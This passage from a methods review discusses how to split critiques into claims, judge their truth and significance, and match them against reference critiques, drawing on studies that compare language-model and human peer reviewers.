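An overall verdict, such as "the answer is wrong" or "answer A is better", should be scored separately from the other claims. Li and colleagues drop standalone verdicts from the list of claims, but they know which answer people preferred, so they can check the verdict separately. They then compute claim-level F1 only on examples where all seven of the compared models chose correctly. MetaCritique has no separate check. If its extraction step drops the verdict, a wrong one goes undetected, and if it keeps the verdict, a wrong one counts as only one wrong claim, as in Vicuna's critique. Either way, the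 score doesn't reflect how much a reader relies on the verdict.

### Suggestions and questions

A suggestion such as "Compare the method with X" is neither true nor false, so an evaluator has to rewrite it as a claim before anyone can judge it. In one worked example from Sun and colleagues, a critic wants a summary to mention the government's response, and the extracted claim is that the correct answer should mention it. To judge that claim, the grading model has to decide what an ideal summary contains. Gusev instead has the extractor state the problem with the existing paper, in the form "The paper does not report X". Anyone with the paper can check this, so it is the better form for truth-based precision.

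A claim that states only the problem leaves out the fix. That does no harm when the fix just restates the problem, as "add error bars" restates "there are no error bars". But a fix that adds information, like the year 1937, should become a second claim, because it can be wrong even when the problem is real.

Some suggestions don't imply a fault. One example from Kim and colleagues is a review item on a chemistry paper. It asks whether the researchers would recommend combining their method with certain more demanding calculations, and adds that this could be an important application. The scientists in Kim's study had to rate each item's main point as correct or incorrect, but it is hard to say what would make this one incorrect. Advice like this should be judged on its usefulness and left out of a truth score.

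Gusev counts a question as a claim only if it implies a defect or a missing result, so "Why no error bars?" is a claim and a plain request for an explanation is not. *Peerify* filters out rhetorical questions after extraction. The filter removes real criticisms phrased as questions unless the extractor has already turned them into statements.

### Hedged claims

A grader who reads literally can hardly mark "the date may be wrong" as false, so a critique that hedged every sentence would have nearly perfect precision. *Peerify* removes speculative statements, which makes sense in a benchmark that needs checkable claims, but a critic who tentatively points out a real fault should get some credit for it. Li and colleagues tell the extractor to preserve qualifiers. Gusev counts a point even if the reviewer later softened it or marked it as resolved.

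The most defensible rule is probably to keep the hedge in the claim's text but score the claim by whether the suspected fault exists. "The date may be wrong" then counts as true for the Canberra answer and as false for an answer with the right date. This is a little harsh on critics who say they are unsure, because a wrong hedged claim counts against them as much as a wrong confident one. An evaluator who cares about the difference can mark the hedged claims and report how often they are right.

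### Claims that depend on an earlier sentence

Nearly all the rules require a claim to stand alone, because a sentence like "This makes the second comparison wrong too" can't be understood outside its paragraph. Gusev's extractor must write each claim in at most 25 words, replace "it" or "the method" with the name of the thing, and add no facts, fixes or severity that the reviewer did not state. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a method for fact-checking reviews, similarly requires each statement to name the method, dataset, table or equation that it is about.

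Rewriting a critique can introduce errors that the critic didn't make. An extractor that attaches "this" to the wrong noun turns a true criticism into a false one. Critics of language-model output also use "the answer" for both the answer they are criticising and the correct one, and Sun and colleagues had to warn GPT-4 about this in the prompt. Gusev requires a verbatim quotation beside each claim, as do Li and colleagues. The quotation lets a person trace a bad verdict back to a bad rewrite.

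A claim can also be grammatically complete but depend on something outside the critique, as in "The first sentence is wrong." MetaCritique's extraction and recall steps don't give GPT-4 the criticised answer, so nothing in its input shows that the first sentence is the one about the date. A critic who found the wrong date but described it by position might therefore get no credit for it. Showing the extractor the criticised work would fix this, but the extractor might then add details that the critic never gave.

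### Repetitions

Sun and colleagues do not instruct GPT-4 to merge repeated points. Three of the true units in Vicuna's critique of the Kevin answer make the same complaint, that the justification is unclear. Counting them as one would leave five units, three of them true, and lower precision from 0.71 to 0.60. Repeating a true remark therefore raises truth-based precision and repeating a false one lowers it, even though the repetition adds nothing new to the critique.

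Gusev merges restatements within a review, and *Peerify* removes exact and near duplicates. Li and colleagues deliberately keep repeated claims. They match each extracted claim to at most one human point, so a repeated claim goes unmatched and lowers the score. Suppose the human critique makes four points and the critique under test makes three claims, all of which match. F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. If the critic repeats one claim, F1 falls to 6/8, or 0.75. Under the prompt by Wang and colleagues, any critique that repeats itself scores 0. Li and colleagues report a measure of each kind, so the same repetition could lower a critique's score by about 0.1 on one and reduce it to 0 on the other.

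When precision measures truth, merging repeated claims is the right choice, because repeating a statement does not make it more accurate. Any penalty for padding should be reported as a separate score.

### Claims that something is missing

Critics often report absences, such as missing error bars or no mention of a rival theory. These claims are true or false like any other, and the extraction rules accept them. *PremiseCheck* includes omissions among the things a reviewer can make claims about. Checking an absence takes more work than checking an error, though. A grader can tell from the first sentence whether the date is wrong, but has to read the whole paper, including the appendix, to confirm that it has no error bars.

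A critic can also make any number of true claims of this kind. It could list a hundred things the Canberra answer leaves out, such as the airport and the national zoo, and have a truth-based precision of 1. An omission is a fault only if the work should have included the missing thing, and that judgment of relevance needs its own check.

Lists of omissions are also hard to count. "There is no comparison with A, B or C" is one sentence, but under Gusev's rule it is three claims if each comparison would take a separate experiment. Three undefined symbols are arguably one claim if the author could define them all in one paragraph.

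### Too fine and too coarse

No one seems to have measured how the choice of unit alone changes a critique's precision and recall. The closest evidence comes from Gusev, who had the language model GPT-6 Luna extract claims from 218 reviews that Kim and colleagues had split by hand into 1,930 items. The model's claims covered almost exactly the same criticisms as the items. At least one claim fell in 96.7% of the items, and only 0.7% of the claims fell outside all of them. But the model listed 3 more claims per review than the hand-split average of about 9 items, because it identified more than one problem in 30% of the items.

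Gusev gave the same instructions to four models in a separate check of 510 papers from all his sources. GPT-6 Luna found an average of 7.6 claims per review, and the other three averaged 7.4. These similar averages suggest that the written definition affects the count more than the choice of model does, although the models may still have disagreed about individual reviews.

Splitting a critique too finely fills the score with background facts and also loses the connections between statements. Suppose a critic writes that the Canberra answer gets the sizes of the cities wrong because it gives no populations. The answer does get the sizes wrong and gives no populations, so only the "because" is mistaken. If the sentence is split into those two claims, both pass and the critic's bad reasoning goes unrecorded.

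Cutting a critique too coarsely puts true and false statements under one verdict. Kim and colleagues print an item in which an AI reviewer expects a method's central calculation to fail when the inputs become too similar. The item quotes and comments on the paper, its source code and a software manual. It makes roughly twenty separate statements, including that a test of the code produced an error. The scientists gave each such item a single verdict on whether its main point was correct, so this item would still count as correct if its main point held but the reported test had never taken place. The limit of five items per paper may have encouraged the AI reviewers to write long ones.

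Coarse units also make two critiques look more alike. In reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gusev found an overlap of 12.0% between reviewers when they had to raise the same problem, and 33.6% when they only had to criticise the same part of the paper. Under the looser rule, a reviewer who thinks an experiment is too small agrees with one who thinks it is badly described, although the authors would have to answer the two criticisms separately.

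An evaluator can avoid much of this by working at two levels, the review item and the statements within it. *PremiseCheck* treats each item as an argument and splits it into the statements its conclusion depends on. For machine-learning reviews, it allows at most one statement of general knowledge, and only if the conclusion depends on it. This rule would keep most of the facts about sunlight out of the count. Each item remains a unit, so a long explanation need not outweigh a short one.

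In the same way, the criticism of the Canberra date would count as one problem, recorded as having a real fault, true reasons and a wrong fix. Precision over faults would be 1/1 and precision over fixes 0/1. People looking for errors in the answer would use the first figure, and anyone about to let a model revise the answer would want the second.

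## Judging whether each claim is true and relevant

After a critique is split into claims, a judge marks each one good or bad. The resulting truth-based precision depends on what the judge could see and what they were looking for.

### What the judge needs to see

A judge can check some claims using only the criticised work. The Canberra critique's claim that the population figure is wrong (H2) fails because the answer gives no such figure. But nothing in the answer shows when Parliament moved, so to check the claim that the date is wrong, the judge needs outside evidence or a reference answer, which MetaCritique supplies.

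Reference answers suit short questions with one right answer, but nobody has a corrected copy of a new scientific paper, so a judge of peer reviews has to rely on the manuscript, the literature and knowledge of the field. In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) studied criticisms from 60 reviews of 41 rejected submissions to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They also collected 56 papers that the reviewers had cited, because checking a complaint that an idea is old requires the earlier publication.

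Some of the knowledge needed to judge a claim may not be in any document. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing but considered it irrelevant, because CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. A judge with only the paper and general ideas about open science would probably have accepted the criticism.

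Web access gives the judge more evidence but can also reveal the answers. Kim and colleagues used papers that journals had already published along with the referees' reports, so they blocked the publishers' sites for both the AI reviewers and the model that later judged reviews automatically.

### Four ways a criticism can fail

A verdict of "bad claim" can cover four different failures:

| Failure | Example, about the Canberra answer | Why it fails |
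|---|---|---|
| The criticised passage does not exist | "The population figure is wrong" | The answer gives no population figure |
| The passage exists but is not wrong | "Canberra is not the capital" | It is the capital |
| The passage is wrong, but for another reason | "The date is wrong because Parliament sat in Sydney until 1927" | Parliament sat in Melbourne |
| The criticism is true but trivial | "The answer does not mention Parliament House" | Adding it would not correct anything |

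The easiest failure to catch is usually a critic citing a passage that doesn't exist, but critics also claim that something is missing when it is there. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper had a calibration procedure for this, with its own equation. A judge who checked only the sentence that Claude quoted would have missed the procedure.

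Recognising that a passage is not wrong takes knowledge of the subject. An AI reviewer called one statistical method unsound because it replaced an optimisation problem with a simpler rule. Both scientists who rated this criticism marked it incorrect, and Kim and colleagues explain that this is a standard shortcut in the field.

Experts can disagree about a criticism that finds a real problem but gives the wrong reason. One reviewer objected to a paper's calculation of the power of a jet from a distant galaxy, but was wrong about which formula the paper had used. One scientist marked the criticism incorrect. Another accepted it because the broader concern about applying low-frequency formulas to a high-frequency measurement was still valid. Judging the problem and the reason as separate claims lets experts accept one and reject the other.

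Whether a claim is trivial also depends on the field. An AI reviewer questioned a battery paper that reported seemingly impossible efficiencies of slightly above 100%. Both scientists rated the point not significant, because small overshoots are a familiar measurement artefact.

### Why "this step is wrong" is easier to check than "this explanation is shallow"

If a critique claims that the third step of a proof divides by zero, a judge can check by reading that step. Checking the claim that an explanation is shallow requires a standard of depth, which the critic has not stated and which depends on the reader. Three sentences about Canberra might be enough for a quiz but not for a history essay. Two careful judges could agree about everything an explanation contains and still disagree about whether it is shallow.

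The critic can make such a claim easier to check by naming what is missing, as in "the answer does not explain why the government chose the site." The judge can then at least confirm the omission.

Before building their dataset, Ou and colleagues had five researchers label the same criticisms from five reviews. The researchers agreed more on what a criticism was about than on whether it was justified. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.78 on whether a criticism was about novelty, 0.52 on whether it concerned related work and 0.45 on whether it alleged insufficient evidence. It was only 0.13 and 0.18 on whether the criticism was well founded and how subjective it was, though the paper's table and text disagree about which figure is which. The sample was small and the labellers were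 co-authors of the paper, but the difference is large.

Alpha was zero on whether a criticism was about clarity, partly because reviewers use "unclear" for other complaints. For example, "It is unclear whether the method differs from Y" is a claim that the method is not new.

### Why truth alone is a poor standard

As the Canberra critique showed, true but useless remarks raise truth-based precision. If a critique makes $m$ claims, of which $c$ are true, and the critic adds $t$ such remarks, its precision becomes

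$$\frac{c+t}{m+t}$$

which approaches 1 as $t$ grows. A critique with six true claims out of ten has a precision of 0.6. With ten remarks such as "the answer mentions Sydney", it has a precision of 16/20, or 0.8.

The incentive reverses if a claim has to be both true and important to count. If all six of the original true claims were important, the critique's score would fall from 0.6 to 6/20, or 0.3, after the padding. But the judge then has to decide what is important, which is harder than deciding what is true.

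### Correctness, then significance, then evidence

Kim and colleagues put both decisions into a cascade, a series of questions in which a criticism has to pass one to reach the next:

1. Correctness: is the main point correct and clearly stated? The scientists were to answer no if they had "any slight doubt".
2. Significance: is the point significant, marginally significant or not significant? Typos and matters of style are marginal, and a point is not significant if the review would be better without it.
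3. Evidence: does the reviewer support the point well enough with evidence or reasoning? The scientists answered this only for points that were at least marginally significant.

A criticism is fully positive if it is correct, has the top significance rating and has enough evidence. The share of fully positive criticisms is a stricter kind of precision, and it is the product of three rates:

$$P(\text{fully positive}) = P(\text{correct}) \times P(\text{significant} \mid \text{correct}) \times P(\text{enough evidence} \mid \text{correct and significant})$$

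The vertical bar means "among those that are". For GPT-5.2's criticisms, the product is 0.869 × 0.677 × 0.996 = 0.586. For those of the human reviewers the scientists rated best, it is 0.936 × 0.535 × 0.954 = 0.478.

It makes sense to ask whether a fault exists before asking how important it is. But stopping at the first question when the fault doesn't exist discards some information. A false accusation of a fatal error can waste weeks of authors' time, while a false report of a typo wastes a minute, yet both count the same.

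### What 45 scientists found

Kim and colleagues ran the largest study in this literature in which experts did such a check by hand. Of its 82 papers, 73 came from *Nature Communications*, and for each one the referees' reports and the manuscript they had read were public. Three AI reviewers read the same manuscripts and could also search the web and inspect figures, supplementary files and code.

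The 45 scientists included 23 faculty members and 9 doctoral students. They spent 469 hours on the 2,960 criticisms and received no training beyond written guidelines. For each paper, they also named the best and worst human reviewer. The table gives averages over papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
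| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

Like GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini made a larger share of incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but more of their correct criticisms were significant. GPT-5.2's lead of about 12 points on the fully positive rate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), while Claude's and Gemini's leads could easily be. The top-rated human was a demanding comparison because the scientists picked that reviewer after rating every criticism.

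The next table shows where criticisms dropped out. It counts each rating separately, so a criticism that two scientists rated counts twice, and the percentages differ slightly from the averages over papers.

| Outcome | Top-rated human | Lowest-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 73 (6%) | 117 (14%) | 58 (13%) |
| Correct but not significant | 166 (15%) | 232 (28%) | 30 (7%) |
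| Correct but only marginally significant | 330 (29%) | 212 (25%) | 94 (21%) |
| Significant but short of evidence | 26 (2%) | 28 (3%) | 1 (0%) |
| Fully positive | 544 (48%) | 244 (29%) | 259 (59%) |

GPT-5.2 and the lowest-rated humans are correct in 87% and 86% of their criticisms here, respectively, but GPT-5.2's fully positive rate is twice as high. The difference in fully positive rate comes almost entirely from minor criticisms, which truth-based precision counts as successes.

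#### The five-item cap

The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues call the cap a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. It limits how much they can cover, but it probably helps them on any measure that is a share of the criticisms made, since a reviewer limited to five points will drop the weakest ones. The prompt also told the models to report only significant issues and warned them that experts would check their claims, whereas journals expect referees to mention small things too.

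One later result suggests that the cap matters less than the instructions. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to fifteen, the model wrote about seven per paper instead of four, and an automatic judge passed a slightly larger share of them (95.5%, up from 93.8%). The model seems to have stayed selective without a tight limit. No one ran a comparable test on human reviewers, for example by asking each to pick their five best points.

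The comparison suggests that an author is more likely to find one of GPT-5.2's criticisms useful than one from the best human reviewer. But the best human reviewers gave more useful criticisms in total, with 544 fully positive ratings against GPT-5.2's 259 on nearly the same papers. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases, a less impressive result than its 12-point lead suggests.

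#### How far the scientists agreed

Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them. But nearly nine in ten ratings were "correct", so two people rating at random in those proportions would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one answer dominates and was 0.82.

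The counts are easier to interpret than either statistic. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist marked incorrect, both marked only 36 incorrect. The two disagreed on about four out of five of the suspected false criticisms, which are the ones truth-based precision is supposed to catch.

The scientists gave the same significance rating to 59.9% of the criticisms that both considered correct. The fully positive rate depends heavily on this rating, and the evidence question removes very few criticisms, so GPT-5.2's lead comes mostly from the judgment on which experts agreed least. Averaging over 82 papers reduces the effect of individual differences between raters, but it would not remove a general preference for the AI reviewers' style. The scientists could recognise that style because every AI criticism came in the same format, with quotations.

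### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists also wrote comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of them into 16 kinds of weakness in the AI reviews. Five kinds made up almost three quarters of the total:

- ignorance of what a field treats as normal, as with the CERN paper (54 comments)
- harsh or unrealistic demands (46)
- claims that something is missing when the paper contains it (37)
- repetition among the three AI reviewers (28)
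- vague or wordy criticism that does not ask for any definite change (24)

Most of the 100 comments about norms and demands concern criticisms that are literally accurate, so a judge who tests only truth would pass them. The researchers suspect that false reports of missing material arise when a model runs out of room for a long set of files and replaces some of them with its own summary, but they did not test this. These categories come from comments about AI reviewers, so they don't show how often human reviewers make the same mistakes.

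The scientists also praised the AI reviewers, most often for checking statistics (45 comments) and reading the authors' code (28). One scientist wrote that they rarely inspect code because it takes so long.

Vagueness was also the main problem that Ou and colleagues saw when they asked models to criticise a specific claim in a paper. They compared each criticism with what a human reviewer had written about the same claim. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified between 80% and 86% of the models' criticisms as raising a different issue. Such criticisms can still be valid, but when the researchers read the models' criticisms, they found them mostly generic, and some wrongly denied that the paper discussed the claim at all. The four models, which included GPT-4o itself and OpenAI's o1, were older than those in the *Nature* study and lacked its tools for inspecting code and searching the web, so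 the results are a poor guide to current models.

*CLAIMCHECK* tests whether a criticism is grounded, meaning that it disputes something the reviewed paper actually asserts. Annotators had to name the claim that each criticism disputed, and they managed this for 120 of 168 criticisms. A criticism of a passage that doesn't exist fails this test. But the dataset deliberately leaves out complaints about missing experiments or literature, so applying the test to every criticism would reject many good ones.

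Models were also poor at making human criticisms more specific. Judges compared 20 pairs of original and rewritten criticisms per model and most often saw no difference. Some rewrites removed line numbers and quotation marks, which made the disputed passage harder to find.

### Replacing the scientists with a model

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, an automatic version covering 78 of the papers. For each paper, $G$ is the set of criticisms by the AI reviewer being tested, and $R$ is the set of human criticisms that the scientists rated fully positive.

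$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{criticisms in } G \text{ that a judge model rates fully positive}}{\text{criticisms in } G}$$

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{criticisms in } R \text{ that some criticism in } G \text{ also makes}}{\text{criticisms in } R}$$

The benchmark averages precision, recall and F1 over papers. Precision here does not depend on the human reviews, so a criticism that no human reviewer made can still raise it. Recall is measured against the human criticisms, but false and trivial ones no longer count. Human reviewers left an average of ten fully positive criticisms per paper, so an AI reviewer limited to five will usually miss some.

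Claude Opus 4.5 had the best F1 (50.9) of the twelve models tested under the five-item cap, with a precision of 75.5 and a recall of 38.4. GPT-5.4 had the highest precision (93.8) but a recall of 26.6.

#### How well the judge model agrees with experts

The researchers tested three possible judge models on the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated. The table gives the percentage of ratings on which each judge agreed with the first scientist.

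| Judge | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9 | 56.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0 | 56.9 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 54.0 | 87.4 |
| Second scientist | 85.8 | 59.9 | 88.0 |

The models come close to the second scientist, but on correctness that is a low standard. A judge that marked every criticism correct would have matched the two scientists' ratings 88.9% of the time on average, which is higher than any figure in the correctness column.

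GPT-5.4 rejected 23 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists considered incorrect, but it also rejected 41 of the 743 that both considered correct. So almost two thirds of its 64 rejections in these clear cases were mistakes.

Most of the mistaken rejections happened when GPT-5.4 found something in the paper that partly answered a criticism and treated it as a full answer. For example, one reviewer asked for consistent reporting of sample sizes. GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper usually reported them, but the reviewer's complaint was that it didn't always do so. Human reviewers wrote 29 of the 41 good criticisms that GPT-5.4 rejected, and AI reviewers wrote 10 of the 13 bad ones that it accepted. Kim and colleagues think the model penalises informal wording and trusts precise technical language too readily.

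Using several judge models might not help. On significance, the three models' judgments matched one another much more closely than any model's matched the scientists', so the models appear to share a standard that differs from the scientists'.

The benchmark's precision scores are also much higher than the scientists' ratings for two of the three models that appear in both. The comparison is approximate, because the benchmark covers four fewer papers and used a later version of the reviewing software.

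| AI reviewer | Fully positive, rated by scientists | Fully positive, rated by the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The ranking is the same, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini grows from 10 points to about 36. The judge's instructions probably explain part of the increase. The judge was told to call a criticism significant if addressing it would improve the paper and to ignore errors in minor details, whereas the scientists were told to reject a main point if any part of it was incorrect. The benchmark's precision is therefore more useful for ranking reviewers than for estimating how many of their criticisms an expert would endorse, and the size of the gaps between reviewers is also uncertain.

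### Well-argued criticism is not always important

A judge model that relies on precise wording may favour critiques by other models because of their form. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human and model-written reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They split the reviews into single points and coded each weakness by its target and by how the critic argued. The target could be a fact, a procedure, a concept, or the submitting authors' awareness of their work's limits and place in the field. The argument codes followed the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished a bare claim from one with evidence, a stated link between evidence and claim, and replies to objections.

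Model-written weaknesses more often had an explicit argument, while human reviewers more often criticised the ideas behind a paper and its place in the field. The study shows that the structure of an argument and the level of the problem it addresses can vary separately, so a judge has to assess them separately. It cannot show which reviews were better, because the codes do not record whether a criticism was correct.

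Yang and colleagues also tried prompting the models to focus on what expert reviewers care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims. On a sample of 600 papers, this narrowed some of the differences from human reviewers, but mainly made the models' criticisms more formally argued.

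## Matching claims to a reference critique

To compute recall or match-based precision, a grader has to decide whether a claim in the critique under test describes the same problem as a claim in the reference critique. The two critics rarely use the same words. One may write that the date is wrong, while the other writes that the answer should say 1927. A grader that matches too loosely gives critics credit for problems they never found, while one that matches too strictly denies them credit because of phrasing.

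### The vague claim

Suppose a critic of the Canberra answer writes only, "The answer contains factual errors." The claim is true, so truth-based precision is 1. Recall depends on the matching rule. R1 (the date), R2 (the coast) and R3 (the city sizes) are all factual errors, while R4 is an omission.

| Matching rule | Reference claims covered | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same general subject | R1, R2 and R3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
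| Same general subject, one match per claim | One of R1, R2 and R3 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| The critique must imply the reference claim | None | 0 | 0 |
| Same problem in the same place | None | 0 | 0 |

Under the loosest rule, a five-word critique that would fit any wrong answer scores far higher than the critique made up of H1 to H4, which had an F1 of 0.375 but did locate one error.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) guards against this by instructing its grading model not to count a human reviewer's point about a specific technical flaw as captured if the model-written review offers only a vague, generic criticism. The study covers 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system that several computational-linguistics conferences share. The grading model, Qwen3.6-35B, splits each human review into points and looks in the model-written review for observations with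 the same meaning. Recall is the share of the human points it finds, calculated separately for strengths and weaknesses.

Of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 had the highest recall of weaknesses, about 0.48 on accepted papers and 0.54 on rejected ones. Recall was generally higher for strengths, where Gemma 3 27B, an open model, reached about 0.59 and 0.48. These figures come from each model's best run.

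Hatzel and colleagues did not compare Qwen's matches with human judgments, so we don't know how faithfully it applied the rule about vague criticism. Qwen was also one of the six reviewers, although it didn't have the highest recall on either strengths or weaknesses. Its instructions include noting extra points that the human reviewer did not make, but these don't affect the score, so adding points to a review can raise its recall but not lower it.

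### Implying a claim and raising the same problem

Sun and colleagues' recall rule, under which a critique covers whatever it states or implies, tests for entailment, which works in one direction. If an answer puts Canberra on the coast, the criticism that Canberra is inland implies that the answer contains a factual error, but the general remark doesn't imply the specific one. The vague critic therefore gets no credit for R1, R2 or R3. If the vague remark were in the reference critique instead, H1 would cover it, and so would any other correct factual criticism. This makes a reference critique full of general remarks easy to cover.

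Entailment can also give credit to a critic who noticed no fault. Suppose the critic writes, "This is an accurate description of Australia's inland capital." The sentence implies R2, that Canberra is inland, but the critic has approved an answer that contradicts it.

A grader avoids this by asking whether both critics raise the same problem in the same place. Kim and colleagues divide a criticism into its target (the part of the paper it concerns), the criticism itself and the evidence for it. If one reviewer objects that Figure 2 has no error bars and another that its colours are hard to tell apart, they share a target but make different criticisms. If both complain about the error bars, their criticisms match, even if they cite different passages as evidence. Among human reviewers, 43.8% of one reviewer's criticisms shared a target with another's, but only 25.8% also raised the same problem.

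"The same place" can be ambiguous, because one mistake can appear in several places. If a wrong figure is in both a table and the abstract, one reviewer may cite the table and another the abstract. Gusev therefore asks whether the authors could answer both claims with one fix or one reply. A complaint that a theorem relies on an unrealistic assumption matches a complaint that the assumption fails for a common type of neural network. A complaint that a paper doesn't report its running cost does not match a complaint that the method is expensive, because the authors could answer the first with a measurement but would have to defend or change the design to answer the second. This test suits critiques meant for revision, because it matches claims by how the authors would respond to them.

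### How many matches one claim may have

Many-to-one matching allows several claims in the critique under test to match the same reference claim, while one-to-one matching allows each claim at most one match. Suppose a critic of the Canberra answer makes three claims: the city sizes are wrong, Sydney is larger than Canberra, and Melbourne is larger than Canberra. All three match R3, so recall is 1/4 under both rules, but match-based precision is 3/3 under many-to-one matching and 1/3 under one-to-one matching.

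One-to-one matching distorts scores when the two critiques are split into claims differently. If the reference critique listed Sydney and Melbourne as separate claims, a critic who wrote that both cities are larger would get credit for only one, despite having found both errors. The best remedy is to split both critiques by the same written rule and merge restatements within each before matching one-to-one.

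Recall also depends on which claims the grader pairs. Suppose a critic makes two claims, "The first two sentences are wrong" and "The date is wrong." The first could match R1 or R2, but the second could match only R1. If the grader pairs the first claim with R1, the second is left unmatched and recall is 1/4. If the grader pairs the first claim with R2, both claims match and recall is 2/4. A short program can find the pairing with the most matches, so a language model doesn't need to make this choice.

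With one-to-one matching, the measures in this literature are closely related. If the critique under test has $h$ claims, the reference critique has $r$, and $m$ pairs match, then

$$P = \frac{m}{h} \qquad R = \frac{m}{r} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{h+r} \qquad \text{overlap coefficient} = \frac{m}{\min(h, r)}$$

where $P$ is match-based precision. The overlap coefficient is always the larger of $P$ and $R$, so it can be high when a short critique repeats a few points from a long one.

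### Liang and colleagues: extract and match

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of matching early and on a large scale in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024. They had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and 1,709 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, then compared its criticisms with those of the human reviewers.

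GPT-4 first listed the criticisms in each review. It then compared two lists for the same paper and returned the pairs that raised the same concern, with an explanation for each. In early trials GPT-4 matched criticisms too leniently, so the researchers had it rate the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10 and kept only pairs rated 7 or higher. A rating of 5 meant similar themes from different angles, and 7 meant points that largely agreed but differed in some details.

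Three of the researchers checked the matching by labelling 12,035 pairs of comments without seeing GPT-4's decisions. They found 780 matches. GPT-4 had found 685 of these, a recall of 0.878, and had matched another 197 pairs that the researchers considered different, for a precision of 0.777. So even with the cutoff, GPT-4 reported about 13% more matches than the researchers found. People also found the task hard, with two labellers agreeing 89.8% of the time on a sample where GPT-4 had matched half the pairs.

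| Comments checked | Compared with | *Nature* family | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | One human reviewer of the paper | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| A human reviewer's | Another human reviewer of the paper | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4's | All human reviewers of the paper | 57.55% | 77.18% |
| GPT-4's, from a different paper | One human reviewer of the paper | 0.43% | 3.91% |

The table shows the share of comments that had a match. To make the human comparison fair, the researchers capped the human reviewer's comments at the number GPT-4 made on the same paper.

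The last row is a control for generic criticism. The researchers paired GPT-4's comments on one paper with human reviews of another, from the same journal and subject area or the same conference year. If most of GPT-4's comments had been generic enough to fit any paper, many would still have matched. Almost none did for the *Nature* family, though the ICLR figure of nearly 4% suggests that some generic comments matched there. Any matching procedure should have a control like this, since it would show whether the procedure gives credit for generic claims such as "the answer contains factual errors."

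### Gusev: grouping claims into problems

Gusev used stricter matching to test whether reviewers of the same paper have begun to repeat one another. The ICLR part of the study covers 85,466 papers and 299,168 reviews, from 2020 to 2027.

GPT-6 Luna first extracts the claims from each review, with a verbatim quotation for each claim. In a separate step, it receives the claim lists from all reviews of one paper, without the reviews themselves. It identifies the parts of the paper that the claims concern, then groups claims only if one fix would answer them all. When unsure, it must keep them apart. A group can hold at most one claim from each review, so the matching between any two reviews is one-to-one. The study measures overlap with the overlap coefficient, averaged over pairs of reviewers and then over papers.

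#### How well the method works

Gusev also checked the extraction on the *CLAIMCHECK* dataset, where Luna quoted from 94.2% of the 168 weaknesses that experts had marked. The figure was 96.7% on the criticisms that Kim and colleagues had separated by hand. A quotation generally counted if it shared five consecutive words with the marked passage. These figures are good evidence that Luna found the right passages, but weaker evidence that it described each problem correctly.

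Gusev found no public dataset in which people had marked which claims in different reviews state the same problem. So three other models (Sol 6.1, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro) grouped Luna's claims for 507 papers, and Gusev used their majority vote as the standard. Luna's matches had a precision of 83.6% and a recall of 78.4%. Raw accuracy would be useless because only about one pair of claims in a hundred was a match, so a grader that never matched anything would be about 99% accurate. The majority vote can't rule out mistakes that all the models share.

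Another test comes closer to having a known right answer, because Luna rewrote human reviews while keeping their points and then grouped the claims from each original with those from its rewrite. It matched 94.7% of the original claims when it had only polished the language and 86.2% when it had rewritten the review from an outline. Some claims may have gone unmatched because their points were lost in rewriting or extraction, so these figures probably understate how well Luna recognises a reworded claim.

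Finally, each of the four models ran both steps on its own, on a sample of papers chosen to cover every venue and period.

| Model | Overlap between reviews of the same paper | Overlap between reviews of different papers | Rise at ICLR from 2026 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.1% | 0.4% | 7.0 points |
| Sol 6.1 | 10.9% | 0.5% | 9.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.8% | 0.5% | 7.9 points |
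| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 14.7% | 1.0% | 9.6 points |

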